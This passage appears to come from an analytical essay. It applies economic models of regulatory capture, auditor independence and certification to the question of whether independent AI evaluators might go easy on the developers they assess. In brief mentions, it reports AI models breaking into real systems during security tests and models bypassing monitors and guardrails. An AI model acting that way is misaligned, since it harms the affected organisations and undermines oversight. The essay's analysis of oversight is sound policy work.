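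The evidence on the *revolving door*, in which overseers later take jobs with firms whose work they judged, is mixed. De Chiara and Schwarz cite Tabakovic and Wollmann's study of American patent examiners, who granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. Other inventors cited these patents less, which suggests that the examiners had applied a lower standard. The favouritism was weaker when recessions and similar shocks made hiring less likely. Kempf, however, found that the more accurate credit analysts at Moody's were more likely to get jobs with the banks whose securities they rated. If developers hire reviewers for their skill, the prospect of a job could make reviewers more careful.

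Access can also work as a public reward. Developers announce which evaluators they have invited, so other evaluators can see what sort of report leads to another invitation. So far the visible cases don't show that an evaluator must be lenient to be invited back, since METR has criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI and still works with them.

### Fear of complaints

Leaver's own theory involves neither bribes nor jobs at the regulated firm. Her officials want to make good decisions, but they also want other people to think them competent. (The *American Economic Review* published the article in 2009.)

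Officials in her model are either more or less able, and each knows which. An official gets imperfect evidence about whether a firm's costs are low, which makes a tough decision right, or high, which makes a generous one right. The firm knows its true costs and makes clear that it will complain publicly, or "squawk", about a mistaken tough decision but keep quiet about a mistaken generous one.

An able official can accept this, because her tough decisions will usually turn out to be right. A less able official knows she is more likely to embarrass herself, so if she cares enough about her reputation, she will sometimes be generous even when her evidence calls for toughness. She won't always do so, because if only able officials were tough, toughness would look like a sign of ability and she would want to be tough too. Officials therefore make too many generous decisions, and this bias grows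 as reputation becomes more important.

Leaver tested this on the state commissions that regulate American electricity companies. A company's prices were based on its past costs until a formal review changed them, so it kept the savings if its costs fell. A commission was therefore being tough on the company when it opened a review. Commissioners serving short terms would soon need other jobs, so they should worry more about their reputations and open fewer reviews. A theory based on bribes predicts the opposite, because a long term gives the company and the commissioner more time to build a corrupt relationship.

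Her data cover 99 companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Five states changed the length of commissioners' terms during this period, mostly by shortening them, and their average term fell from 6.6 to 4.8 years. Another 24 states kept long terms throughout.

| States | Companies facing a new review, 1982 | Companies facing a new review, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed terms, mostly to shorter ones | 63.6% | 4.6% |
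| Kept long terms | 57.1% | 24.5% |

Reviews became rarer everywhere, but their rate fell 26.4 percentage points more in the states that changed their terms. The standard error is 14.6 points, so the difference is only weakly significant.

Leaver's regressions, which control for other differences between companies and states, support the same conclusion. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the yearly chance of a review by about 6 percentage points on average. The effect was about 12 points where costs had fallen most and zero where they had risen most, as her theory predicts. She also estimates that cutting terms by a year raised the average household's bills by about $20.50 a year. She assumes each household used about 30,800 kilowatt-hours, which looks much too high for electricity alone, so the real increase was probably smaller.

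Another reason for caution is that the records often don't show whether the company or the commission asked for a review. But if companies had been asking for price rises, longer terms should have gone with higher prices, and Leaver found lower ones. Commissioners with longer terms may also open more reviews because they have had time to learn the job. Leaver replies that reviews dropped abruptly after states cut terms, whereas experience would have declined gradually. That is reasonable, but without data on individual commissioners she couldn't settle the question.

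Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* objects that Leaver rejects only a narrow form of capture, in which a firm trades favours for generous treatment and reputation plays no part. A large company can complain louder, sue more often and influence an official's later career, so fear of its complaints could itself count as capture. This seems right, but Leaver's findings still fit poorly with the simplest repeated-game explanation, because commissioners who had longer to deal with the same companies were, if anything, stricter with them.

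The same one-sided criticism can affect AI evaluators. A developer has the data and the motive to publicly correct an evaluator that wrongly calls its model dangerous. It has no reason to complain if the evaluator wrongly calls the model safe, and most outsiders won't know about the mistake. Evaluators who doubt their own technical judgment, or who had only a few days to test a model, have the most reason to avoid criticism by being lenient. However, Leaver thinks the bias would probably shrink as more informed groups get involved, and journalists and independent researchers do complain about AI evaluations that look lenient.

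### Relying on what the firm provides

In Agrell and Gautier's model, published in final form in 2017, the regulator is lenient with the firm because the firm does some of the regulator's work. The government pays the regulator to study the firm's costs. A good study is expensive, and the government can see that it has received a study but can't check how accurate it is. The firm offers the regulator a free but less accurate study, which the regulator passes on to save the expense of doing its own. The firm gains too, because it keeps more extra profit when the government knows less about its costs.

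Agrell and Gautier call this *soft capture*. Neither side threatens the other or owes it anything, so there is no deal to enforce and very little to detect.

One of their examples is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates safety at work. Between 1971 and 2004, the number of workers it covered rose from 58 million to 115 million, while its staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100. It relied heavily on standards written by trade associations and on industry's figures. For a 1974 rule on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make plastics, industry consultants estimated that compliance would cost $1 billion, but it actually cost between $228 million and $278 million. In Sweden, the energy regulator endorsed a service standard that the electricity industry had drawn up in 2001. When parliament pressed the regulator for independent rules, it proposed rules with much the same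 structure and payments.

Of the four theories, this one fits an unpaid evaluator best. An evaluator that takes no fees is still short of staff and time, and ready-made material from a developer saves both. It is natural to start from the developer's own test results, its summary of a staff survey or the transcripts it has selected, and an evaluator with four days may not get much beyond them.

Agrell and Gautier's mechanism is the only one of the four that can work without bad intent. Martimort's regulator has to be open to a side deal, De Chiara and Schwarz's officials hide proof of danger for a salary, and Leaver's less able officials ignore their own evidence to protect themselves. The regulator in Agrell and Gautier's formal model isn't entirely innocent, since it takes the government's money for work it didn't do. But the mechanism only requires that using the firm's information is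 easier for the overseer than gathering its own, which can be true for an honest evaluator.

An AI evaluator can tell readers where its information came from, which this regulator doesn't do. Readers can then trust the conclusions less, although they may not know how much less.

Agrell and Gautier also find that the firm provides better information when the regulator is more capable of investigating for itself, because the information has to be good enough to keep the regulator from doing its own study. The fuller transcripts that OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators fit this finding, since a less skilled team might not have noticed the gaps in the first set.

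## Does serving more firms make an evaluator harder to capture?

Serving more firms usually makes an evaluator harder to capture if bad news comes from one developer at a time and the other developers would drop an evaluator found to be lenient. An evaluator with several clients depends less on each one and has more to lose if its leniency is exposed. This protection weakens when many developers have the same problem, when discovery is unlikely, or when developers keep using an evaluator that has lost its credibility.

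### Many clients as a deposit

The best-known argument that more clients make an overseer more honest comes from accounting. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that large audit firms are more independent than small ones because they have more clients. As Simunic and Stein (1986) explain in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, her argument starts by assuming that an auditor has to learn how a new client works, so the first year's audit costs more than later ones.

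Suppose a client needs two years of audits, and an audit costs any auditor 120 in its first year with the client and 100 in its second. In the second year, a new auditor would have to charge at least 120 to cover its costs, so the existing auditor can also charge 120 and earn a profit of 20. Auditors anticipate this profit and compete for the client by bidding below cost in the first year, down to 102 if the discount factor δ is 0.9.

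The 20 is a *quasi-rent*, income above the cost of continuing the work, which the auditor loses if the client leaves early. It gives each client some power over its auditor. But an auditor that helps one client mislead investors may also lose its other clients when the public finds out. An auditor with 50 such clients would risk 1,000 to save 20, while an auditor with two would risk only 40. The combined quasi-rents therefore work like a deposit, or "collateral bond", that the auditor forfeits if caught cheating.

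AI evaluators may have something similar. Learning a developer's systems takes time, but it makes the evaluator's next assessment cheaper and better. METR would have access and influence at stake instead of fees.

Simunic and Stein object that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much after the first year. The argument can hold without such a fall, since any income above cost would serve as a deposit. Their other objection is more relevant to AI. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the chance that the auditor both discovers a problem in the client's accounts and reports it. A large deposit gives the auditor a reason to report problems, but it is less clear why it would help the auditor find them.

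*Fixed Costs, Audit Production, and Audit Markets* suggests part of an answer. Some of an auditor's investments serve all of its clients, so the number of clients affects how much is worth investing. Similarly, an evaluator that builds a good test of hacking skills can use it on four developers' models.

The evidence that bigger auditors are better is mixed. Simunic and Stein describe a study of 51 listed companies that switched between the eight largest audit firms and smaller ones. Share prices tended to rise when a company moved to a large firm and fall when it left one, but the average differences were not statistically significant. Jere Francis, an accounting researcher whose early studies favoured the large firms, says later work finds them better only under specific conditions.

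The whole firm may be the wrong unit for judging how much an auditor depends on a client. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied 6,747 American clients of the five largest audit firms. No client accounted for as much as 0.2% of the total sales of its audit firm's clients. But local offices find the clients, run the audits and sign the reports, and the average client accounted for about 8% of the total sales of its office's clients. Reynolds and Francis found no sign that offices were lenient to their largest clients, but an office has more reason than the whole firm to worry about losing one.

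AI evaluators look more like small audit offices than large audit firms. Reynolds and Francis mention an Australian auditing standard which suggested that no client should regularly provide more than about 15% of an office's fees. An evaluator with four equal clients gets 25% from each. It would need at least seven to get below 15%, and there are barely that many frontier developers. The six METR employees inside Anthropic are a bit like an office with one client, even though METR as a whole has several.

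### How much future business does honesty need?

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz 2004, published in the *International Journal of Industrial Organization* in 2005) gives a fuller model. In it, a certifier is anyone who inspects a product and announces its quality, such as a test laboratory or an auditor.

In each period a new producer arrives with one product. Its quality is a random number between 0 and 1, and buyers would pay that amount if they knew it. Only the producer knows the quality in advance. Without a certifier, buyers pay the average, 0.5, for every product, so producers of good products get too little. The certifier offers to measure the quality and announce it for a fee *f*. If *f* = 0.25, producers with a quality above 0.5 buy a certificate, and the others sell without one for 0.25, their average quality.

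A producer with a bad product would like a false certificate. If the certifier announced a quality of 1, the producer could sell for 1 instead of 0.25, so it would pay a bribe of up to 0.75. Buyers discover the true quality after using the product, and from then on they never trust the certifier again. The certifier therefore stays honest if the largest bribe is worth no more to it than its future profits:

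λ(1 − *f*) ≤ δ*π* / (1 − δ)

Here *π* is the average profit per period from honest certification, and *λ* is the fraction of the bribe's value that benefits the certifier, which is 1 for cash and lower for indirect favours. Strausz thinks *λ* was below 1 for the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which allegedly received lucrative extra business in return for approving the false accounts of the energy company Enron.

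Suppose that inspections cost nothing, bribes are in cash and δ = 0.9. At a fee of 0.25, half of the producers buy certificates, so *π* = 0.125 and the certifier's future profits are worth 1.125. This is more than the largest bribe, 0.75, so the certifier stays honest. If it shared the market equally with a rival, its future profits would be worth only about 0.56, and it would take the bribe. No fee would keep two equal certifiers honest here. A certifier with more business has more future profit to lose, while the bribe from any one producer stays the same size. This is why Strausz finds that honest certification has economies of scale, even though inspecting twice as many products costs twice as much.

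The model also implies that a certifier must charge more than its costs to stay honest, because otherwise it has no future profits to lose. Strausz shows that the fee may even have to be higher than the one that maximises a monopoly certifier's profit. A higher fee discourages some producers of decent products from buying a certificate. This raises the average quality and price of uncertified products, so a false certificate is worth less. The effect seems to matter little in practice. With free inspections and cash bribes, the profit-maximising fee keeps the monopolist honest if δ is at least 0.857, and the fee most favourable to honesty lowers this threshold only to 0.854.

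Competition pushes fees down. With δ = 0.9, one certifier can stay honest at a fee as low as 0.13, but only if it gets every customer. Buyers won't trust a certifier that charges less, and two certifiers can't both be honest at that price, so the market ends up with a single certifier. Other models are more favorable to competition. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets (2017)* finds that a second certifier can discipline the first if each seller uses only one of them.

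Strausz also considers producers who come back regularly and asks why they don't build their own reputations for honesty. If four producers take turns selling, one per period, buyers can trust a producer's own claims only if δ is at least about 0.90. They can trust an outside certifier who serves all four if δ is at least about 0.85. The threshold is lower for the certifier because it stands to lose the future business of four producers but can collect only one producer's bribe at a time.

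This last point is the main reason to expect an evaluator with four developers to be more honest than one with a single developer, and it depends on the developers taking turns.

By the same reasoning, Strausz suggests that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the 2002 American law that separated auditing from consulting, could make auditors less honest because it leaves them with less future profit to lose. But an auditor's consulting work for a client also depends on that client's goodwill. An auditor that can't sell this work has less to lose from offending the client as well as from being exposed, so the overall effect could go either way.

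### An example with four developers

A small example, which doesn't come from any of these papers, shows what happens when developers don't take turns. An evaluator has *n* engagements of equal value. A harsh finding ends the engagement with that developer with probability *q*. (The earlier calculation of the cost of a harsh finding used *p* for this probability.) A lenient finding is exposed with probability *p*, and exposure ends all *n* engagements.

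If only one developer has a bad finding, an honest evaluator expects to keep *n* − *q* engagements and a lenient evaluator expects to keep (1 − *p*)*n*. Honesty therefore pays when

*pn* ≥ *q*

If a developer always ends the relationship after a harsh finding (*q* = 1), a 25% chance of exposure is enough to deter an evaluator with four engagements from leniency. If that developer were its only client, exposure would have to be certain. So far DeAngelo is right that having more clients makes an evaluator harder to capture.

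Now suppose that all four developers have a bad finding at once, perhaps because they train their models in similar ways. Each lenient report has a separate 10% chance of leading to exposure. If the evaluator is lenient to *m* of the four developers, it expects to keep

(1 − *p*)^*m* × [*m* + (4 − *m*)(1 − *q*)]

engagements. The first part is the chance that none of its lenient reports comes to light. The part in square brackets adds the engagements it protects by leniency to those that survive a harsh report.

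| Developers treated leniently (*m*) | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.35 | *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20 | 2.60 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.06 | 2.66 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 2.67 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 2.77 | 2.66 | 2.55 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.62 | 2.62 |

The evaluator does best by being honest about all four developers when *q* is 0.2, lenient to two of them when *q* is 0.35, and lenient to all four when *q* is 0.5. The advantage of being lenient to two at 0.35 is tiny.

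With *q* at 0.35 and only one bad finding, the same evaluator would have been honest, because *pn* is 0.4. Common faults change its choice because it would probably lose some engagements anyway after harsh reports on the other three developers, which leaves fewer to lose through exposure. Being lenient to one developer saves 0.35 engagements on average and puts 2.95 at a 10% risk, an expected loss of only 0.295. Each further lenient report carries a larger expected loss, since the evaluator has more engagements left to lose. The expected loss from a third would be 0.365, which is more than the 0.35 saved, so the evaluator stops at two.

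The four developers in this example are identical, yet the evaluator gives two of them mild reports and the other two harsh ones. This split occurs only when *q* is between about 0.31 and 0.40. A reader would naturally but wrongly conclude that two of the developers were safer or that the evaluator had favourites.

### When one discovery exposes everything

In the table, an evaluator that is lenient to all four developers has a 34% chance of exposure, because any of the four reports could expose it. But if the developers share one fault, a single event might reveal all the lenient reports together. If the chance of that event is 10% whether the evaluator has been lenient to one developer or to four, an evaluator that has been lenient to one can be lenient to the others at no extra risk.

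The evaluator now expects to keep 3.6 engagements if it is lenient to everyone and 4(1 − *q*) if it is honest. Honesty does at least as well only when *p* ≥ *q*. This condition doesn't depend on the number of clients, so four clients give this evaluator no more protection than one. Even at *q* = 0.2, where honesty does better in the table, leniency is now expected to keep 3.6 engagements and honesty 3.2.

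Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, studied a similar problem among companies that compete in several markets. They found that when the markets are identical, competing in more of them doesn't make it easier to keep prices high. Economists had worried that it would, since undercutting a rival in one market could start a price war in all of them. But a company that expects a price war everywhere might as well undercut its rivals everywhere at once. If cheating gains it 10 in one market and later costs it 8, cheating in four such markets gains it 40 and costs it 32, so it cheats in both cases.

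Competing with each other in more than one market can help companies keep prices high when the markets are not identical. Suppose cheating gains a company 10 and costs it 8 in the first market, but gains it 10 and costs it 15 in the second. Cheating in both gains it 20 and costs it 23, so the companies can keep prices high in both markets, even though they couldn't have done so in the first market alone.

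Differences between developers can help an evaluator stay honest in the same way. Suppose the chance of exposure is 10%. An evaluator whose only client ends the engagement after 15% of harsh findings would rather be lenient. If it also works for a developer that never punishes criticism, it expects to keep 1.85 engagements by being honest and 1.8 by being lenient, so it prefers honesty. A developer that tolerates criticism therefore makes its evaluator more honest about other developers.

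The number of clients also matters more if losing the last one is much worse than losing one of four. *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* shows that contact between markets always makes collusion easier when extra profit is worth less to a company the more it already earns. For an evaluator, this effect favours honesty. If an evaluator needs only one client to survive, then in the single-discovery case with *q* = 0.2, it has a 90% chance of survival if it is lenient to all four developers. If it is honest, it has a 99.8% chance, because it fails only if all four drop it.

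However, this calculation assumes that each developer decides independently whether to stay. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) found that when an audit office loses a major client in an industry, it loses more clients from that industry over the next two years. The other clients may be reacting to signs of bad service, so this doesn't show that they leave because an auditor was honest. But if the four developers always stayed or left together, an honest evaluator's chance of survival would fall to 80%, and leniency would be the safer choice.

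### Would developers leave a lenient evaluator?

The calculations so far assume that every developer leaves after exposure. But a developer that wants mild reports has a reason to leave a lenient evaluator only if outsiders stop believing its reports.

Andersen is the example that best fits the theory. It lost public credibility after the Enron scandal and collapsed. But some of its clients followed their old audit teams to other firms, so the individual auditors may have lost much less than Andersen did.

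An AI developer might care less about its evaluator's reputation than a listed company does. If it only wants to show that it has an external evaluator, as the White House accord calls for, a discredited one might be enough. A developer with a lot to hide might even prefer an evaluator with a record of leniency. If exposure ends only a fraction *s* of the engagements, honesty about a single bad finding is in the evaluator's interest when *psn* ≥ *q*. If *q* = 1 and two of four clients would stay, the chance of exposure has to be at least 50%, compared with 25% if all four would leave.

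The closest case to a test of this in AI involves a mistake, not leniency. In May 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real computer systems during security tests run by Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the breaches involving all four companies' models were part of the same issue. OpenAI said the test environment had live internet access, although its models had been told they were in a simulation. In August, after three of the companies had made their cases public, OpenAI and Anthropic said they were still working with Irregular (Globes, *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, 2026).

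So at least two of the four engagements continued after a public and embarrassing failure. The developers may have forgiven an honest mistake that Irregular had fixed, and they might treat deliberate leniency differently. But they also had few alternatives. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, which relays a CNBC report, quotes an AI executive who calls Irregular one of the few organisations with the skills for this work and names METR and Apollo among the others. Similarly, Ascher (2008), in *The Audit Industry*, counts only four firms in the world that can audit the major global corporations.

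When evaluators are scarce, developers are slower to leave one whose leniency has been exposed, so an evaluator loses less business by being lenient. But developers are also slower to drop one that has been harsh, so it loses less business by being honest. These opposite effects on honesty would cancel out if scarcity halved both *s* and *q*. Scarcity wouldn't help with a developer that is willing to go without an evaluator.

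### How likely is exposure?

Strausz assumes for simplicity that buyers always learn a product's true quality after they use it, but people who use an AI model may never find out how dangerous it was.

The Irregular case shows how slowly even a dramatic problem can come out. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 of its own test runs. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that two of the affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything until it told them. Irregular told the developers concerned in late July, and they announced it separately over seven weeks, with Google last. During those weeks, Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected any other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

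Leniency should be harder to discover than this. Anthropic had good reason to check whether its models had attacked real companies, but a developer has little reason to check whether it deserved a flattering report. Outsiders mostly can't check either. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors and guardrails, and that most of the results were not public.

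Vague reports can make leniency less tempting, although they are also harder to check. In *Informational opacity and honest certification*, Pollrich and Wagner argue that a certifier reduces the threat of capture by revealing less precise information. If a certifier announces only "pass" or "fail", buyers will mistake a bad product with a false pass for an average passing product rather than a perfect one, so its producer will pay less for the pass. A developer likewise gains less from a false "acceptable" than from a detailed, falsely favorable report.

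Accounting offers a rough idea of how large *p* might be. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases of misreporting by companies, or 17%. If an evaluator with four clients faced the same chance of exposure, honestly reporting a single bad finding would be in its financial interest as long as a harsh report ended the engagement less than about 70% of the time. The 17% figure could be too low, because some of the auditors had probably done nothing wrong and the rate for guilty auditors may be higher. It could also be too high, because the misreporting in these cases had already come to light, while the problems a lenient AI evaluation plays down may never be discovered.

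The Commission was also significantly less likely to charge the largest audit firms. Kedia and colleagues point out that large firms may simply do better audits. But if size itself protects an auditor, *p* falls as *n* rises. This could easily happen in AI evaluation, because few other organisations will have seen enough to contradict an evaluator that serves most of the developers. An evaluator that grew from two clients to four while its chance of exposure fell from 20% to 10% would be no harder to capture than before.

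## Why might an evaluator with few clients be lenient to all of them?

The public wants accurate reports from an evaluator, while a developer with something to hide would prefer mild ones. Having many clients keeps an evaluator honest only if the public eventually learns about its leniency. Developers may learn much sooner, because a developer that supplied the evidence can tell at once that a report is too mild. Developers may therefore come to think of an evaluator as lenient while the public still thinks it strict. If there are only a few developers and they all keep coming back, an evaluator may want this private reputation with all of them.

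### Two reputations at once

*Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets*, by Matthieu Bouvard and Raphaël Levy, quotes two former executives of the credit rating agency Moody's on both reputations. Thomas McGuire said that preserving the agency's track record was its "bread and butter". Mark Froeba said the agency had worked aggressively to replace a culture of getting ratings right with one that was supposed to be "business-friendly".

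Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, describes a rating agency with a *double reputation*: a public one for credibility among investors, and a private one for leniency among issuers, the companies whose securities it rates. He argues that an agency may inflate ratings to build the private one. According to Bouvard and Levy, in his theory the same issuer returns to the agency repeatedly and learns things about it that investors don't know.

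A small example, which isn't Frenkel's, shows how one report can affect the two reputations differently. Suppose an evaluator is either rigid and always reports what it finds, or flexible and always softens bad news. At first, everyone thinks the two types are equally likely. One model in five has a serious problem, and the developer knows whether its own model does. The evaluator examines a model with a serious problem and writes a mild report.

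The public sees only that the report is mild. A rigid evaluator writes mild reports 80% of the time and a flexible one always does, so the public's confidence that this evaluator is rigid falls only slightly, from 50% to 44%. But the developer knows that a rigid evaluator would have reported the problem, so it can be certain that this evaluator is flexible.

In the simple repeated game, the evaluator was lenient because the developer would otherwise have ended its access. Here the evaluator is lenient even without a threat, because it wants the developer to expect leniency next time and therefore choose the same evaluator again.

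The developer learns less from a mild report if honest evaluators also miss problems. If a rigid evaluator overlooks 30% of them, such a report raises the developer's confidence that the evaluator is flexible to 77% instead of 100%. The developer may well attribute a mild report to lack of time if the evaluator tested for four days, but would be more likely to see one as a favour if the evaluator spent three months inside the company. So deeper access, which helps an evaluator find problems, also makes its leniency easier for the developer to recognise.

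### Why few clients matter

A private reputation for leniency helps the evaluator only if the developer that noticed the leniency comes back. Suppose developers take turns, and each one that has learned that the evaluator is lenient gives it extra benefits worth 3 on every later visit. The expected loss from exposure is 5 for one lenient report, and the discount factor from one assessment to the next is 0.95. With four developers, each returns at every fourth assessment, and one developer's future benefits are worth about 13 today, compared with 0.25 if there are 50 developers. In this example, the evaluator gains from leniency when there are nine developers or fewer.

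The evaluator does the same amount of work in each case, so this effect is separate from the protection an evaluator gets from having more business to lose.

Each developer learns how lenient the evaluator is from the reports on its own models, so the evaluator has to be lenient to every developer to build a private reputation for leniency with each, even if it has no favourites. If developers shared their reports, one lenient report might be enough to impress them all, but one harsh report could also put them all off. Developers have little reason to tell rivals about faults in their own models, although employees who change companies might.

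Frenkel concludes that these incentives may lead agencies to inflate ratings in markets with few issuers. He uses this to explain why agencies inflated ratings specifically for mortgage-backed securities (bundles of home loans) and collateralised debt obligations (repackaged bundles of debt) during the 2008 financial crisis.

Mahmoud Elamin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, has a different explanation for why rating agencies did badly with these products and well with ordinary bonds. He thinks the important difference was whether anyone could verify a rating. In his model, there is no equilibrium in which the agency reveals what it knows if nobody can verify its ratings, but a sufficiently patient agency reveals everything if there is any chance of verification.

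If Frenkel and Elamin are both right, these products had few issuers and their ratings were hard to verify, so we can't tell from the crisis alone which feature mattered more. AI evaluation has both features. Under either explanation, more checking by outsiders would help. In the example with four developers, tripling the chance of exposure would raise the expected loss from leniency to 15 and make honesty the better choice. Frenkel's argument also implies that it would help to stop issuers from choosing an agency because they privately know it is lenient.

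### When an evaluator is too accurate

Bouvard and Levy show that an overseer can want to be less accurate even if it has no private reputation. In their model, a certifier inspects products for sellers who know whether their product is good. The certifier always passes good products and catches some of the bad ones. Sellers pay a fixed fee before learning the result, so the certifier's income depends on how many of them apply.

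Sellers of good products want the certifier to be as accurate as possible, because buyers then pay more for what it certifies. Sellers of bad products also benefit from that higher price, but only if the certifier fails to catch them, so they avoid a very accurate one.

For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 sellers have good products. Buyers pay 1 for a product they know is good and nothing for one they know is bad, and applying costs 0.2. The lowest prices that good sellers would accept are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Bouvard and Levy's equations then give these results:

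| Share of bad products the certifier catches | Good applicants | Bad applicants | All applicants | Bad products caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 120 | 160 | 60 |
| 60% | 60 | 150 | 210 | 90 |
| 71% | 100 | 150 | 250 | 107 |
| 75% | 120 | 120 | 240 | 90 |
| 78% | 142 | 64 | 206 | 50 |

The certifier earns the most when it catches about 71% of bad products. If it catches 78%, it attracts more good sellers but loses more than half of the bad ones.

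A certifier with a poor reputation for accuracy therefore works harder than it would if it didn't care about its reputation, because it needs to attract good sellers. One with an excellent reputation deliberately makes its inspections less precise to attract bad sellers later. In AI evaluation, making inspections less precise would mean running weaker tests and reporting the results honestly.

Frenkel's rating agency wants investors to keep believing it is strict, whereas Bouvard and Levy's highly trusted certifier wants everyone, including buyers, to think it a little less accurate than they do now. The sellers in Bouvard and Levy's model also never return, so the certifier's leniency doesn't depend on having a few regular clients.

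Bouvard and Levy also find that competition makes a trusted certifier even less precise if sellers can use several certifiers at once. The certifiers then share customers, and each has a reason to be more lenient to offset the other's accuracy. If a second certifier in the example independently catches half of the bad products and charges a negligible fee, the first certifier's most profitable catch rate falls from 71% to 43%. AI developers do use several evaluators at once, but these often study different risks, whereas both certifiers in the model judge the same quality.

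### Building trust and then spending it

Rating agencies accused of leniency replied that leniency would be too dangerous for their reputations. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) finds that this defence holds only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products.

We can see why by comparing two agencies that would each earn an average of 100 a year if honest. Each rates one complex product a year, half of these products are bad, and issuers pay only for good ratings. A false rating has a 10% chance of being exposed, which would put the agency out of business. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agency's future income is worth 900, so the expected loss from a false rating is 90.

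The first agency earns 80 a year from other work and charges 40 for a good rating. It gains 40 from a false rating and expects to lose 90, so it stays honest. The second earns only 20 from other work and charges 160. It lies because it gains 160 from a false rating. In this example, which is simpler than the published model, an agency stays honest only if at least 55% of its income comes from other work.

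Mathis and colleagues also find that when complex products are a major source of income, the agency always has some chance of being too lax, and is certain to inflate ratings once its reputation is good enough. This is surprising, because an agency with a better reputation seems to have more to lose.

One possible reason is that the public more easily forgives an evaluator it trusts. Suppose an honest evaluator misses 10% of serious problems and a lenient one never reports any. Each time the public learns of a missed problem, the odds that the evaluator is honest fall to a tenth of what they were. If the public starts out 99% confident that the evaluator is honest, its confidence falls to 91% after one discovery, 50% after a second and 9% after a third. The first lenient report to come to light therefore does little damage to the public's trust, but the next would do much more.

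This suggests a cycle in which an evaluator earns trust through honest work, uses up some of it by being lenient, and then becomes strict again to regain it. If the public understands this, it will trust a perfect record less, so the evaluator will have less reason to build one.

Bouvard and Levy's certifier also becomes laxer when people trust it a lot, but it gains nothing immediately from being lax. In Mathis and colleagues' theory, the agency always wants to look more accurate, but it is sometimes willing to damage its reputation for immediate income.

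As evidence, Mathis and colleagues show that the three main agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to a growing share of subprime mortgage securities over eight years, other things being equal. This fits their theory, but Frenkel's theory or the boom itself could also explain it. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, point out that the value of a reputation depends on fees, the chance of default, competition for analysts and expectations about the future. All of these change over time, so agencies could have become more lenient without any change in how much investors trusted them.

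### What AI developers can see

The few frontier developers keep returning to the same evaluators with new models, and they know much more about the evaluations than the public does. For example, Anthropic knows what it redacted from METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research, so unlike readers, it can judge whether METR's conclusions were mild.

A developer that comments on a draft can also see which criticisms the evaluator drops, softens or keeps. The developer could learn from this how accommodating the evaluator is, even if the final report is fair. METR and Redwood Research disclosed the changes they made to their Hugging Face report after OpenAI's feedback, which gave the public some of the information that an evaluator's private reputation would depend on. A list of the changes OpenAI asked for, including those the evaluators refused, would have given the public more of this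 information.

A developer may know less about its product than these theories assume. A bank that sells mortgage securities may know that the loans behind them are bad, but an AI developer often doesn't know what its new model can do, which is one reason to have it evaluated. If an evaluator finds a dangerous capability and tells nobody, the developer won't know it has received a favour. To build a private reputation for leniency, the evaluator would have to show the developer the problem and then leave it out of the public report. People in both organisations would then know about the omission, and any of them could reveal it.

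The income condition in *Rating the raters* also seems to favour METR, which takes no fees from developers, over Apollo Research, which does. But the access and free tokens METR gets from developers could give it a similar reason to please them.

### Who wants a strict evaluator?

The certifier in Bouvard and Levy's model lowers its accuracy only because it earns more when more sellers apply. A nonprofit evaluator may be content with two developers, in which case it has no such reason to lower its accuracy to attract a third.

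However, a nonprofit that wants to make AI safer may be especially keen to examine dangerous models. In the table, the number of bad products caught is also highest at a catch rate of 71%, so an evaluator that only wanted to catch as many bad products as possible would choose roughly the same accuracy as one that only wanted fees.

In Bouvard and Levy's model, sellers can't sell without a certificate, so it is good if bad ones stay away. But AI developers can release models without an independent evaluation, so if a strict evaluator scares one away, perhaps nobody outside the company will examine its model. A somewhat weaker evaluation could then be better for the public than none. This argument is reasonable, but it would also give a captured evaluator an excuse to be lenient.

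Donors are a third audience, and they can punish leniency by withdrawing their money. This should make a nonprofit evaluator more wary of being caught. But if donors see only the published report, they are no better at detecting hidden leniency than anyone else.

Developers may also want a strict evaluator, since a favourable report is worth little if nobody believes it. Suppose customers think there is an 80% chance that a model is safe. A favourable report from an evaluator that passes every safe model and half of the unsafe ones raises this to 89%. If the evaluator passes only a tenth of the unsafe ones, a favourable report raises it to 98%. A developer that knows its model is safe will therefore prefer the stricter evaluator.

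For a developer that knows no more than its customers, the choice of evaluator depends on how confident the customers need to be. If a government agency will buy the model only when it is at least 95% sure that the model is safe, the developer needs the stricter evaluator to win the contract, and has an 82% chance of winning it. But if customers are satisfied with 75%, they will buy the model without any evaluation, and the developer can only lose by hiring a strict evaluator. Governments and large customers can therefore make developers want stricter evaluators by demanding strong evidence, which the White House accord does not require.

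This is a good argument against open leniency, but it is weaker when an evaluator is lenient in private and the public believes it is strict. A developer with a dangerous model would most like that kind of evaluator, so it would choose one with an excellent public reputation, just as a developer with a safe model would.

### Telling the explanations apart

So the fact that developers keep inviting well-respected evaluators is only weak evidence against leniency. METR's continued work with companies it has criticised also doesn't show what it might have left out.

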